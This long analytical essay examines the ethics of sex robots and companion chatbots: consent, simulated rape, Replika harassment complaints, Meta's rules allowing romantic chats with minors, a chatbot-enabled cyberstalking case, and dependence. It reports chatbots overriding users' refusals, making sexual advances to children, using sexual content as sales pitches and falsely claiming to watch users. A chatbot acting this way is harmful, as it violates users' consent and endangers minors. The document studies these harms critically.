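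Sparrow also objects to robots that always say yes, because such a robot would represent a woman who is always available and never refuses, an idea he sees as central to rape culture. Designers therefore face a dilemma, since some users will predictably ignore a robot's refusal, but a robot that can't refuse misrepresents women. Leaving the robot's consent unspoken doesn't help much, because this could suggest that nobody needs to ask. Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to design a sex robot modelled on a woman, though he allows that a robot might be acceptable if it looked so much like a machine that sex with it would represent only sex with a machine.

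Danaher examines related arguments from two other critics. Sinziana Gutiu objects that a sex robot always consents, which removes any need for communication and compromise. Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, objects that designers have modelled the robot on a prostitute, whose client doesn't have to consider her wishes. Both infer from this symbolism that sex robots will have bad consequences. Danaher thinks they are right to be concerned about the symbolism, but he gives two reasons why it doesn't settle the question.

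Designers can change what a sex robot represents. A robot could sometimes refuse at random and always signal agreement clearly before sex, which would represent better norms than most pornography does. The law could ban robots that cater to fantasies of rape or of sex with children. Societies can also change what a practice means. Among the Merina of Madagascar, Danaher notes, a husband is expected to pay his wife after sex as a sign of respect, while elsewhere the same payment would be an insult. The Fore of Papua New Guinea once honoured their dead by eating them, but this spread a fatal brain disease, which gave them good reason to find another way of showing respect. Danaher concludes that the consequences matter most but can't be predicted reliably, so he would treat sex robots as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical research.

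The reply about meaning is stronger than the reply about design. A robot that refuses at random faces the first half of Sparrow's dilemma, because users can ignore the refusal. On many chatbot apps, they can also remove it. A random refusal also represents a woman's "no" as a matter of chance, when a real one usually depends at least partly on what she wants.

Sparrow's argument applies less well to chatbots than to robots. He thinks an always-willing robot is worse than a pornographic film partly because the robot represents a woman for as long as it exists, while a film does so only when someone is watching. A character such as Edda falls somewhere between the two. She can refuse in one story and agree in another, and no woman-shaped object remains when the user closes the app. The argument is also about how products represent women, and Character.AI's popular characters are mostly male.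 It applies best to a product that a company sells as an ideal girlfriend who never says no, because the company chose that message.

### What the user's enjoyment shows

Sparrow thinks that an objection to the user must finally rest on character. His argument comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks what sort of person would do something:

1. A person's character includes what he desires and enjoys as well as what he does to others.
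2. Someone who regularly enjoys a representation of rape shows a cruel and sexist disposition.
3. This enjoyment is therefore a moral fault, even if he never harms anyone.

Danaher proposed something similar in an earlier paper. In his summary of it, he says that a person who simulates such an act with a robot either expresses a desire for the real thing or is troublingly insensitive to what the simulation means to others. Laughing at a racist joke is comparable, because it can reflect badly on someone even when nobody overhears it. Danaher has since put more weight on consequences.

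Defenders of fantasy reject the second premise. Many people believe that fiction and games take place inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral judgements don't apply. A person can enjoy a murder mystery without being murderous. Sparrow has some sympathy for this view, since art would be hard to defend if every thought it aroused counted as a commitment. But he thinks the circle has limits, because we condemn people for enjoying some racist representations.

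Young (2025), in *On the Morality of Enjoying Simulated Rape with Robots*, distinguishes enjoying a simulation as a simulation from enjoying it as a substitute for the real act. In the first case, a person likes the fiction itself, perhaps for the thrill of a taboo, while in the second, the person wants the real act and settles for the simulation. Young argues that if motivation is all that matters, enjoying the simulation with a robot is no worse than enjoying it in a video game or in role play with a partner.

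Mulert replies that the simulation disrespects women and survivors of sexual violence no matter how the user enjoys it. That may be true of a simulation that others know about, but it doesn't show that the two users have the same character. If they learned that a real woman had been writing the character's replies under duress, one would be horrified, and the other might be pleased or not care. A judgement about character seems to be something that should depend on this difference. But outsiders can rarely see it, and the two users' transcripts might be identical.

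Sparrow acknowledges another awkward consequence of the argument. If cruelty to a robot makes someone vicious, kindness to one should make them virtuous, but he doesn't believe that patting a robot dog makes anybody kind. He suggests that virtue may depend more on action than vice does, and leaves the matter open. A more modest version of the argument would avoid the problem by treating what people enjoy as evidence about their character, to be weighed with everything else we know about them. One dark story would then be weak evidence against an otherwise considerate man, though years spent on nothing else would be stronger evidence.

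### A negotiated fantasy of force

Ana and Leo's scene has much the same content as one a user might play with a chatbot, and in both cases everyone who can consent has done so. Mulert tries to explain why the human scene can be permissible while the use of a robot designed for simulated rape is always wrong.

She starts from the view that simulating a wrong is itself wrong because it disrespects the people who suffer the real thing, though other considerations can outweigh this wrong. The setting can cancel the disrespect if it affirms the value that the simulated act violates. Rape violates a person's sexual autonomy. Ana and Leo's negotiations, safeword and care for each other affirm Ana's, so the scene as a whole becomes an exercise of her autonomy. This can fail even between willing partners. If Ana played a real woman whose rape had been in the news, Ana's consent could not affirm that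 woman's autonomy.

Mulert argues that there is no second person to respect when the partner is a robot, so programming it to negotiate first would add a simulation of respect to a simulation of rape. A critic might reply that if a simulated violation can express real disrespect, a simulated negotiation should be able to express real respect. Mulert answers that disrespect needs only one person, while respect means recognising someone else's claims. A man who burns a rainbow flag alone in his room insults gay people, but raising one there doesn't show them respect in the same way. The example is persuasive about respect, though some readers will doubt that a private act nobody discovers can insult anyone.

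Mulert's conclusion concerns users who act against the robot's simulated will. Many chatbot users may want the opposite, a story in which their own character is overpowered. The story then appears to violate only the user's autonomy, and the user chose the scene and can end it with a tap. That control affirms the user's autonomy much as a safeword affirms Ana's, although no partner is there to honour it. Mulert doesn't discuss this arrangement, but her reasoning gives much less ground for condemning it, and the complaints about a wronged chatbot and a cruel disposition don't fit it well.

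### Overriding a character's "no"

If Edda refuses a kiss, the user can have his character kiss her anyway or regenerate her reply until she agrees. In the first case, her refusal stays in the story, and what follows represents an assault. Regenerating the reply removes the refusal, and the finished text looks better because it shows a woman who wanted the kiss all along. The same app thus offers him both halves of Sparrow's dilemma.

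Neither choice wrongs Edda if she has no interests. Judging the user requires knowing why he made his choice. A novelist may need the assault because the book is about its aftermath. Another user may regenerate the reply because the refusal contradicted six chapters of courtship. It is harder to defend someone who repeatedly sets up refusals for the pleasure of defeating them, or someone who can't bear a refusal even in a story he controls. Philosophers give less attention to the user who can't bear refusal, because his transcripts contain nothing shocking.

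When a filter blocks part of a role play, the user's disagreement is with the company that set the rule. He may be right that a rule against kissing is silly, but he would be wrong to think the company is keeping him from a willing partner, because removing the filter would not give the character a will.

### A survivor rehearsing a refusal

A woman whose former boyfriend ignored her refusals might ask a chatbot to play a pushy man so that she can practise saying no. Because the scene contains coercion, a filter that blocks the subject would probably stop it, even though the exercise is meant to strengthen her ability to refuse.

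Mulert describes a clinical version in which therapists use deepfake technology to create a realistic avatar of a patient's abuser. The therapist controls what the avatar says while the patient confronts it. Mulert thinks the setting can cancel the wrong of simulating an abuser, because its whole purpose is to help the survivor recover a sense of control. It is less clear whether a survivor alone with a chatbot meets Mulert's conditions, because no therapist is present. But the survivor's own autonomy is at stake, and she affirms it each time she refuses, so it would be strange to say that she disrespects survivors.

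The more serious doubts are practical. A therapist can make the avatar a little more insistent when the patient is ready and stop when she has had enough. A cooperative chatbot may apologise at her first "no", which is poor preparation for a man who doesn't. If it has been told to persist, it may continue after the practice has stopped helping her. She can leave, but people who freeze under pressure may find that difficult even with a machine. These are reasons to involve a clinician, but they don't make it wrong for a survivor to try this on her own.

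### What the platforms allow

The philosophers wrote mostly about robots that were rare or imaginary, but *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) looks at chatbots that people already use. The report, which the British government's research funder paid for, sorts the ways chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls into four types.

| Type | What the chatbot does | Example |
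|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse with little or no prompting | Sends the user unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps the user abuse someone else | Gives advice on stalking |
| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse with the user in a role play | Takes part in a story about rape, incest or child sexual abuse |
| Chatbot-normalising | Approves of abuse or makes light of it | Agrees with a derogatory claim about women |

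Zhang and colleagues' label "facilitator" would cover both a chatbot that helps a man stalk his former wife and one that plays a part in a violent story. The new typology improves on this by separating them, since the former wife is in danger. Unless the story uses a real person's likeness, it could harm someone only through what the user later does or through a wider change in attitudes.

McGlynn and colleagues found few restrictions on abusive role play between adults and chatbots. Character.AI's options included rape, incest and underage characters. Chub AI, another platform for character chats, suggested violent rape and domestic abuse as standard categories. Character.AI's rules for users prohibit pornography, grooming and sexual harassment, but the researchers found no public document governing what the model may do in an abusive role play. Some companies don't actively look for breaches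 of their rules, and several treat an abusive reply as the user's misuse, even though it could equally be the model's failure to refuse.

A category shows what a platform lets people look for, but the model may not write it. Many Character.AI users find its chatbots too tame. Still, the categories are the clearest real case for Sparrow's argument about design, because a company that lists sexual violence as a category has made a public decision about what to offer, even if a user can say that a story is a private fantasy.

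The researchers also criticise an exception in OpenAI's published instructions for its models, which forbid gratuitous abuse or harassment "unless explicitly instructed to do so". They worry that role play could trigger it. It also lets an adult who enjoys being insulted ask for insults, and the request then expresses the consent of the only person in the conversation who can give it. The exception is much less suitable for abuse aimed at anyone else.

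McGlynn and colleagues say that simulations can have effects outside the chat by desensitising users and letting them rehearse abuse. They also think it likely that models trained on violent conversations will produce more of them. Both are plausible, but the findings about platforms come from public rules and documents, which can't show that any user went on to offend. Earlier research doesn't supply that evidence either. The team reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls, five of them peer-reviewed. Half of the 12 were about Replika alone, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

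McGlynn argues for acting before the evidence is in. In Durham University's announcement of the report, she points to deepfakes and "nudify" apps, where early warnings were largely ignored while the harm spread. The comparison works well for chatbots that harass users or help stalkers, because those have identifiable victims, as deepfakes do. It doesn't settle how far a society should restrict simulated abuse for what it represents when nobody has yet shown what it causes, and the philosophers couldn't settle that either. McGlynn and colleagues ask for an urgent review of the criminal law on such role play and emphasize incest and child sexual abuse most.

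## When the consent of real people is ignored

One Replika user chose the "brother" setting so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt with them, but it flirted anyway. Whatever philosophers decide about a character's consent, the user is a real person who can refuse, and this one had refused before the conversation began. Companion chatbots can also wrong children, who can't validly consent to sexual role play, and people who have never used the app but whose names and faces someone has turned into a persona.

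### What a user agrees to

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) judge Replika by affirmative consent, a feminist standard under which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific to what happens, revocable at any time, and not burdensome to give or refuse.

Suppose a woman pays for Replika's "romantic partner" setting. She has agreed to romance, but not to a scene in which the character overpowers her, and some paying users complained of such scenes. She can't withdraw if the scene continues after she types "stop", and refusing becomes a chore if she has to downvote the same advance every evening.

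A user's consent may not be informed. Some Replikas told users that they were watching through the camera or had recorded a video. The model had almost certainly made this up, but a frightened user can't easily check whether it's true. One reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after a Replika said it would chase them. Others concluded that the company's employees were typing the messages.

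Users can close the app, which gives them a way out that many victims of harassment lack. But a person who relies on the chatbot to get through bad nights loses that support by leaving, and may put up with the advances instead. Namvarpour and colleagues compare this to a workplace where someone has to tolerate sexual attention to keep a benefit. The comparison goes too far in one respect, since an app can't sack anyone, but it does explain why a user who stays hasn't necessarily agreed to the advances.

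### How a cooperative chatbot overrides a "no"

A chatbot's tendency to cooperate should protect users, because "stop" is a request like any other. Suppose Priya is chatting with Callum, a character whose creator described him as "a charming flirt who never gives up". After an hour of banter he moves to kiss her, and she types, "No. Stop." Her reply comes at the end of a text that may be thousands of words long, most of which favors continuing the flirtation.

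If the model follows the persona, Callum will treat a refusal as a reason to persist. Priya joined in the flirting earlier, and in many of the romances a model has learned from, a hero who hears "stop" tries again a page later. The model also can't be sure whether Priya or her character is refusing. Ana and Leo agreed on a safeword because "no" was part of their scene. Priya has no such word, so the model may treat her refusal as her character's line.

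Even a chatbot that usually gets this right can fail in a long relationship. Suppose it respects a boundary in 98% of the replies where the boundary matters, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it does so 100 times in a row is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

The 98% figure is invented, and real replies aren't independent. A breach that stays in the conversation makes another more likely, and a boundary that Priya set in March may no longer be in the text the chatbot reads in April.

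Teenagers describe something similar in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines their posts about companion chatbots. One wrote that the bots kept making advances and physically restraining the user's character, so the user sometimes had to edit the chatbot's message. This user edited messages to enforce their own refusal, though editing can also erase a character's refusal.

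In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant said that her companion turned every topic sexual. Another had chosen a character that its creator based on a mentally ill man in a book. The character told her not to wear a dress to a party because of the attention she would attract, and it talked about suicide when she tried to end the relationship. The persona may explain much of this, but choosing a troubled character doesn't amount to agreeing to be told what to wear.

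### Eight hundred complaints about Replika

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. An AI model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human annotators read the 1,040 and rejected 240. The researchers sorted the remaining 800 by what had happened.

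| What the reviewer reported | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirting or sexual content used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, votes or stop phrases that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
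| Disturbing role play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviews appear in more than one row. The first row includes reviews by people who had said "no" several times or told the chatbot they were in a relationship. The fourth includes reviews by people who downvoted every advance, and by others who had paid for a sibling or mentor.

Drexel University's press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, states that 22% "of users" had their boundaries persistently ignored. But 22% is the share of harassment complaints that mention persistence, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is among all users.

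The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected, but neither figure shows what share of users experienced harassment. Most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or unusually fond of the app. Someone who felt ashamed may have deleted Replika and told nobody. The filters also removed long reviews, which may have held the most detailed accounts, and favourable reviews, including any that mentioned harassment in passing. Apart from a test sample of 500, nobody checked the negative reviews that the AI model did not flag. Some of these problems raise the count and others lower it, and the reviews don't show which have the larger effect.

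Other apps may also differ greatly from Replika. Character.AI restricted what its chatbots could write, and the Reddit complaints that Kieserman and colleagues studied were far more often about too little sex than too much.

The timing of the complaints is more informative than the percentages, because it suggests that harassment depended heavily on what Replika's developer chose to build. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when male avatars began to send erotic selfies too. (The paper also gives this date as December 2023, which is after its data end.) Press coverage can't explain the peak because it came later. Complaints fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023 and the company restricted sexual features. The new features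 may also have attracted different users, so the timing isn't conclusive.

The restriction that protected these reviewers also upset the man who thought of Lily Rose as his wife, because he wanted erotic role play. The user with the "brother" didn't, so a single rule for everyone was bound to fail one of them, even though both had already stated what they wanted in one of the app's settings.

Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, blames the harassment on companies that train chatbots on their users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. By August 2021, Replika was running on its own model, tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users were young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If most users who gave feedback liked flirting, training could have made the chatbot flirt with everybody, much as it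 can turn a mild preference for agreement into near-certain agreement. This explanation is plausible, but reviews can't confirm what was in the training data.

### Sex as a sales pitch

In the 93 complaints about selling, the chatbot flirts or says it has a picture to share, then sends one that is blurred but recognisably sexual, and the app offers a subscription to reveal it. At the seventh message, a chatbot told one reviewer it had "missed" them and sent blurred lingerie pictures. Another reviewer described being steered towards a $110 subscription before the chatbot had said hello.

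Replika's advertisements came from a character that the user may have chosen as a friend, in a private conversation about, say, a bad week at work. Unlike an advertisement on a bus shelter, they could include a claim to have missed the user. One person had downloaded the app to discuss their problems and was getting on well until the chatbot suggested sending sexy pictures.

Namvarpour and colleagues count paywalls among the ways a chatbot can sexually coerce users. "Coercion" seems too strong for an offer that a user can decline, unless the app withholds something they depend on. The better complaint is that the company used an unwanted sexual advance as a sales technique. The company is responsible for this even if it didn't intend every message, because it designed the blurred image and the payment screen and could see the reviews.

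Replika made sexual advances to people who wanted a friend, but its paywall also hindered people who needed to talk about sex. According to the researchers, a crude keyword detector reserved some subjects for subscribers, so one reviewer who wanted a nonjudgmental listener couldn't mention a "somewhat sexual" problem without paying.

Replika still promoted romance after the 2023 restrictions, with Facebook advertisements in the summer of 2024 that offered flirting, role play and provocative selfies. These advertisements at least tell users what they are buying, so someone who responds to them has agreed to more than someone who downloads "a companion who cares".

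### When the user is a child

With children, a chatbot that follows every request is as much of a problem as one that ignores a refusal. A 14-year-old who starts a sexual role play and asks for more has not given valid consent. Consent requires the ability to weigh risks and benefits, and the other party is a company that knows far more about the product and may profit from prolonging the role play.

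Chatbots can still discuss sex with teenagers. If a girl asks how contraception works, a chatbot can explain it without playing her lover. Unlike the romantic fiction that teenagers read and write, a companion chatbot can address its user by name and adapt the next scene to her replies.

In the Replika study, 21 reviewers said they were minors, including one in elementary school, and some reviewers complained that the role play continued after they had told the chatbot their age. The model may read "I'm 13" as part of the story, just as it may a refusal. A company can prevent this by storing the user's age outside the story, but only if it knows the age and has a rule that forbids such role play with minors.

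In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the story, the rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also permitted comments on a child's attractiveness, with an example involving an eight-year-old, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

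Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The document included a caveat that it didn't necessarily describe ideal replies. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter to Meta that the rules repeatedly used children in examples, even though the company supposedly bars them from its platforms.

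A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made earlier disagreements inside Meta public in January 2026. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes messages from early 2024 in which the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create underage romantic characters. Other employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots for users under 18.

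Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and the cited documents include no messages that Zuckerberg wrote. They also show that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. Both sides can quote the documents accurately, because a company can forbid explicit conversations for 13-year-olds while planning romantic ones for 17-year-olds.

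Other companies have taken similar risks. Knox and colleagues report that xAI put a character that pushed sexually explicit role play into its Grok app, which was rated for ages 12 and over on the iPhone at the time. The rating doesn't show how many children used the character. But someone at xAI had to write the character's persona, so its advances weren't an accident of how a user steered the story.

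### Testing with children's accounts

Before Reuters revealed the rules, The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months, according to its April 2025 investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. In one, a chatbot with actor John Cena's voice took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl, 404 Media reports. Meta staff in several departments had already raised concerns that the chatbots could take part in such scenarios with minors, according to Fortune (2025).

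Information Age reports that Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenarios "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". This is a fair objection to using the tests to measure how often children have such conversations, because reporters looking for a failure will push harder than most teenagers. However, a safeguard for children has to work even when a curious 14-year-old has time to test it, and the leaked rules later showed that a tester could begin a romance with a chatbot without asking it to break any of them.

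After the Journal's inquiries, Meta said it would keep Meta AI out of sexual role play with anyone registered as a minor, according to Information Age. Instagram also began blocking minors from AI Studio, where users make and find characters. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised parents a way to turn off chats with AI characters and said teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, for subjects such as sport and homework, not romance.

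In January 2026 Meta announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause covers people who give a teenager's date of birth and people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software flags as likely teenagers. A rule covering only registered minors would miss a 14-year-old who signed up as 21. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant.

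*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, June 2026) reported that Meta's contractors had used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots, including Character.AI. A company that can test its competitors' chatbots this way can also test its own characters before releasing them. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered restrictions on Meta's chatbots for minors in that state, among other measures, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

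### A chatbot with a real woman's address

A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, James Florence Jr., a Massachusetts man, created at least three chatbots of a woman he knew, on two platforms. He gave them her name, her picture, and details of her life and work. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite them over, according to the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which Florence admitted was true.

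The chatbots were a small part of a 16-year campaign against more than a dozen women. Florence also hacked accounts, posted fake nude images and impersonated his victims on other sites. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025).

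A false profile does nothing until someone reads it, and the person who made it has to answer any messages. A chatbot can hold sexual conversations in the victim's name with many strangers at once, even while the person who made it is asleep. The victim can't correct what it says because she doesn't know the conversations are happening.

### The defence that it is only private fiction

Few people would defend what Florence did. But many people who base a character on someone they know will never show that character to anybody, and they could argue that a private fiction harms no one.

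Suppose Tomas asks his colleague Ines out and she says no. That evening he writes a chatbot persona with her name and manner, and the character says yes. People often daydream about colleagues without asking permission, and a novelist may write a chapter about one and never show it to anyone. If Tomas invents the dialogue, tells nobody and treats Ines properly at work, it is hard to say how he has harmed her.

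Unlike a daydream, his chatbot exists on a company's servers. If he pastes in her messages and photographs to make the character more convincing, he has shared her information without asking her, and a data breach or a sale of the company could give others access to it. Ines might also see the chat on his screen and discover that a copy of her had repeatedly agreed to what she had refused. She could reasonably feel that her answer had not mattered.

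Some people would say that a user wrongs a woman when he uses her identity to simulate consent she withheld, even if she never finds out. This complaint is about disrespect and is less certain than a complaint about harm. It is most persuasive when the scene is sexual and the person has actually refused. It would be strange to make the same complaint about a widow who asks a chatbot to answer in her late husband's style, or a student who practises a difficult conversation with a simulated boss.

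Investigators also found screenshots showing that Florence's private chatbot on Snapchat bore a "striking resemblance" to the woman. The chatbot alone might not have harmed anyone, but along with the stolen underwear in his house and her address on the internet, it was part of the evidence of an obsession.

If Tomas publishes the character, he can no longer call it private. Strangers can then make "Ines" say whatever they like, and her other colleagues may find it. Labeling the chatbot as fictional would stop some people from believing what it says, but it wouldn't stop them from using her for sexual role play. Publishing a character based on a real person can be legitimate when it satirizes public conduct, such as a president's speeches, but Ines has done nothing in public that would justify a similar use of her.

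Sex scenes involving celebrities also require their consent. Meta paid Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench for their voices and assured them that it wouldn't use the voices in sexually explicit conversations. The Journal's tests suggest that the product went beyond what the actors had agreed to. Meta recognised the same principle for images in its leaked rules, which required its image generator to reject a request for Taylor Swift naked and suggested answering a request for her topless with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

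The defence fails completely when the chatbot gives out a real address. The personality and the invitation are invented, but a real woman lives there and opens the door. One of Florence's other victims became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. Her fear came from fake accounts, but a chatbot that impersonates a real person creates the same danger. When Florence went to prison, many of the women were still receiving threats from strangers who had found what he posted.

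## Dependence on a partner that makes no demands

A companion chatbot can also cause trouble for a user who likes everything it does. One teenager wrote on Reddit about a week with 89 hours of screen time and asked how that had happened. Another, who also spent a lot of time on Character.AI, asked why this was bad if it brought them joy. Both posts appear in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). Hours alone don't show whether either teenager needs help.

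### When heavy use becomes dependence

Frequent use refers to how much time a person spends with a chatbot, while attachment is a bond with a particular character. Emotional dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life. Compulsive use continues even though the user wants to stop.

Suppose Gwen talks to a character called Arthur for two hours every evening. If the app replaced Arthur with an equally witty character and she hardly noticed, she would be a frequent user with no particular attachment. If she missed him, she would be attached, which isn't a problem in itself.

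An outage would show whether she is also dependent. She might be sad for a weekend but still go to choir practice. Or she might have given up the choir months ago to talk to Arthur, and be unable to sleep until he returned. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model judged likely to come from teenagers, and some of them describe something like the second case. One user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

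Gwen could be dependent without using the app compulsively, if she is content with her evenings and has never tried to cut down. People can also use an app compulsively without being attached to any character. For example, a man might delete it on Sunday, reinstall it on Tuesday to try one more plot, and forget the characters by the weekend.

### How relief could turn into reliance

A common explanation for dependence on a companion goes like this:

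1. The user feels lonely or upset, and a chat brings relief within minutes.
2. The chatbot is available whenever the feeling returns, so the user gets used to opening the app first.
3. The chatbot asks for nothing back. A friend who listens to Gwen on Monday may need a lift to the hospital on Thursday, but Arthur never will.
4. Friends start to feel like hard work by comparison. The user sees less of them and has more lonely evenings to fill with the chatbot.

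The strongest evidence is for quick relief. Experiments have found that a short session with a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely. The evidence that people keep coming back because companions are always available and demand nothing comes mostly from users' own accounts. In the posts attributed to teenagers, one person described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return. Another liked getting support at once instead of waiting for permission or an appointment.

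There is much less evidence that human company comes to feel more demanding. One person wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. This account fits the explanation closely, but someone who already found people disappointing might say the same thing.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a broader mechanism in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. A chatbot, like a genie, gives users exactly what they want with very little effort, and there is no limit to what they can ask for. This could explain the man with the endless plots as well as Gwen, because it doesn't require the user to be lonely or the character to be kind.

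### What heavy users write on Reddit

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. They could assign 224 of these to a main type. In 125, the writer was absorbed in invented worlds and often preferred them to daily life, which the researchers call escapist role play. In 86, the writer had a strong bond with a chatbot as a friend, partner or free therapist. The other 13 came from people who couldn't stop asking questions.

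The researchers compared these accounts with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's checklist of six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, using the activity to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, distress without it, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Of the 197 entries that mentioned any symptoms, 55% described preoccupation, 32% conflict and 23% relapse.

The methods that help people stop may depend on the type of dependence. Trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account, helped in 13 entries and failed in 15. Hobbies and substitutes such as drawing or writing stories worked better for role players, helping in 18 of 19 entries. Making real connections helped all four people with a companion who reported trying it, but none of the three role players who did. These numbers are very small, but the difference makes sense, since someone who misses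 a story may not be looking for company.

Few of the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied describe the clearest signs of addiction. The researchers searched a Character.AI forum for words such as "addict" and "obsess" and kept 318 posts whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17. In 19% of the posts the writer was frustrated with their own use, in 14% they felt attached to a character, and in 13% they put the app above everything else. Only 5% described quitting and going back, and under 2% described needing more and more. The true shares could be higher, because a short post may leave out a great deal. But many teenagers who use the language of addiction may be describing guilt or fondness rather than addiction.

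In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied Griffiths' checklist on a much larger scale. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and used an AI model to extract 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a chatbot. The model also identified the chatbot's role in each exchange, and the researchers grouped these roles into ten kinds. The chatbot was a friend in 36% of the exchanges and a romantic partner in 31%.

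The signs of addiction differed by the chatbot's role. Chatbots more often dominated users' thoughts and routines when they were soulmates (32%) or romantic partners (29%). Disruption to work, relationships or personal goals was more common with coaches (25%), "guardians" that warn users away from harm (19%) and friends (17%). The disruption figures are some evidence against romance being the main danger, though people who want a coach may already be struggling with work or other goals, and they are more likely to mention these in a post.

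The labels also need caution. One user sent a chatbot boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. The researchers give this as an example of two signs of addiction, although it could equally describe the early weeks of an ordinary romance. They also relabel Griffiths' sign of needing more over time as "attachment to chatbot", which blurs the difference between being fond of a character and using it more and more. Soulmates account for under 2% of the exchanges, or about 144, so the 32% figure is based on fewer than 50 exchanges.

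None of these studies can show how common dependence is, because the researchers looked in forums where people discuss chatbots, and two of the teams searched specifically for accounts of addiction. The posts do show that some people want to stop and can't, which matters because critics have questioned whether chatbot addiction causes real impairment.

### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked).

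The researchers measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, separately from problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. Their main analysis had roughly this form, with age and gender added:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × assigned group + d × daily time + error.

The table gives the estimates of c for two of the comparisons, and of d.

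| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.03 (may be chance) | No clear effect | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Group assignment had very small effects. The largest is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and favours the chatbot that sounded warmer. People who discussed personal topics also became slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. Neither result fits the idea that dependence comes mainly from warmth and confiding. However, the advantages of voice faded among people who used it more.

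Even these comparisons are harder to interpret than they look, because people with the engaging voice chose to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice makes people more dependent partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for daily time removes that part of its effect from the estimate.

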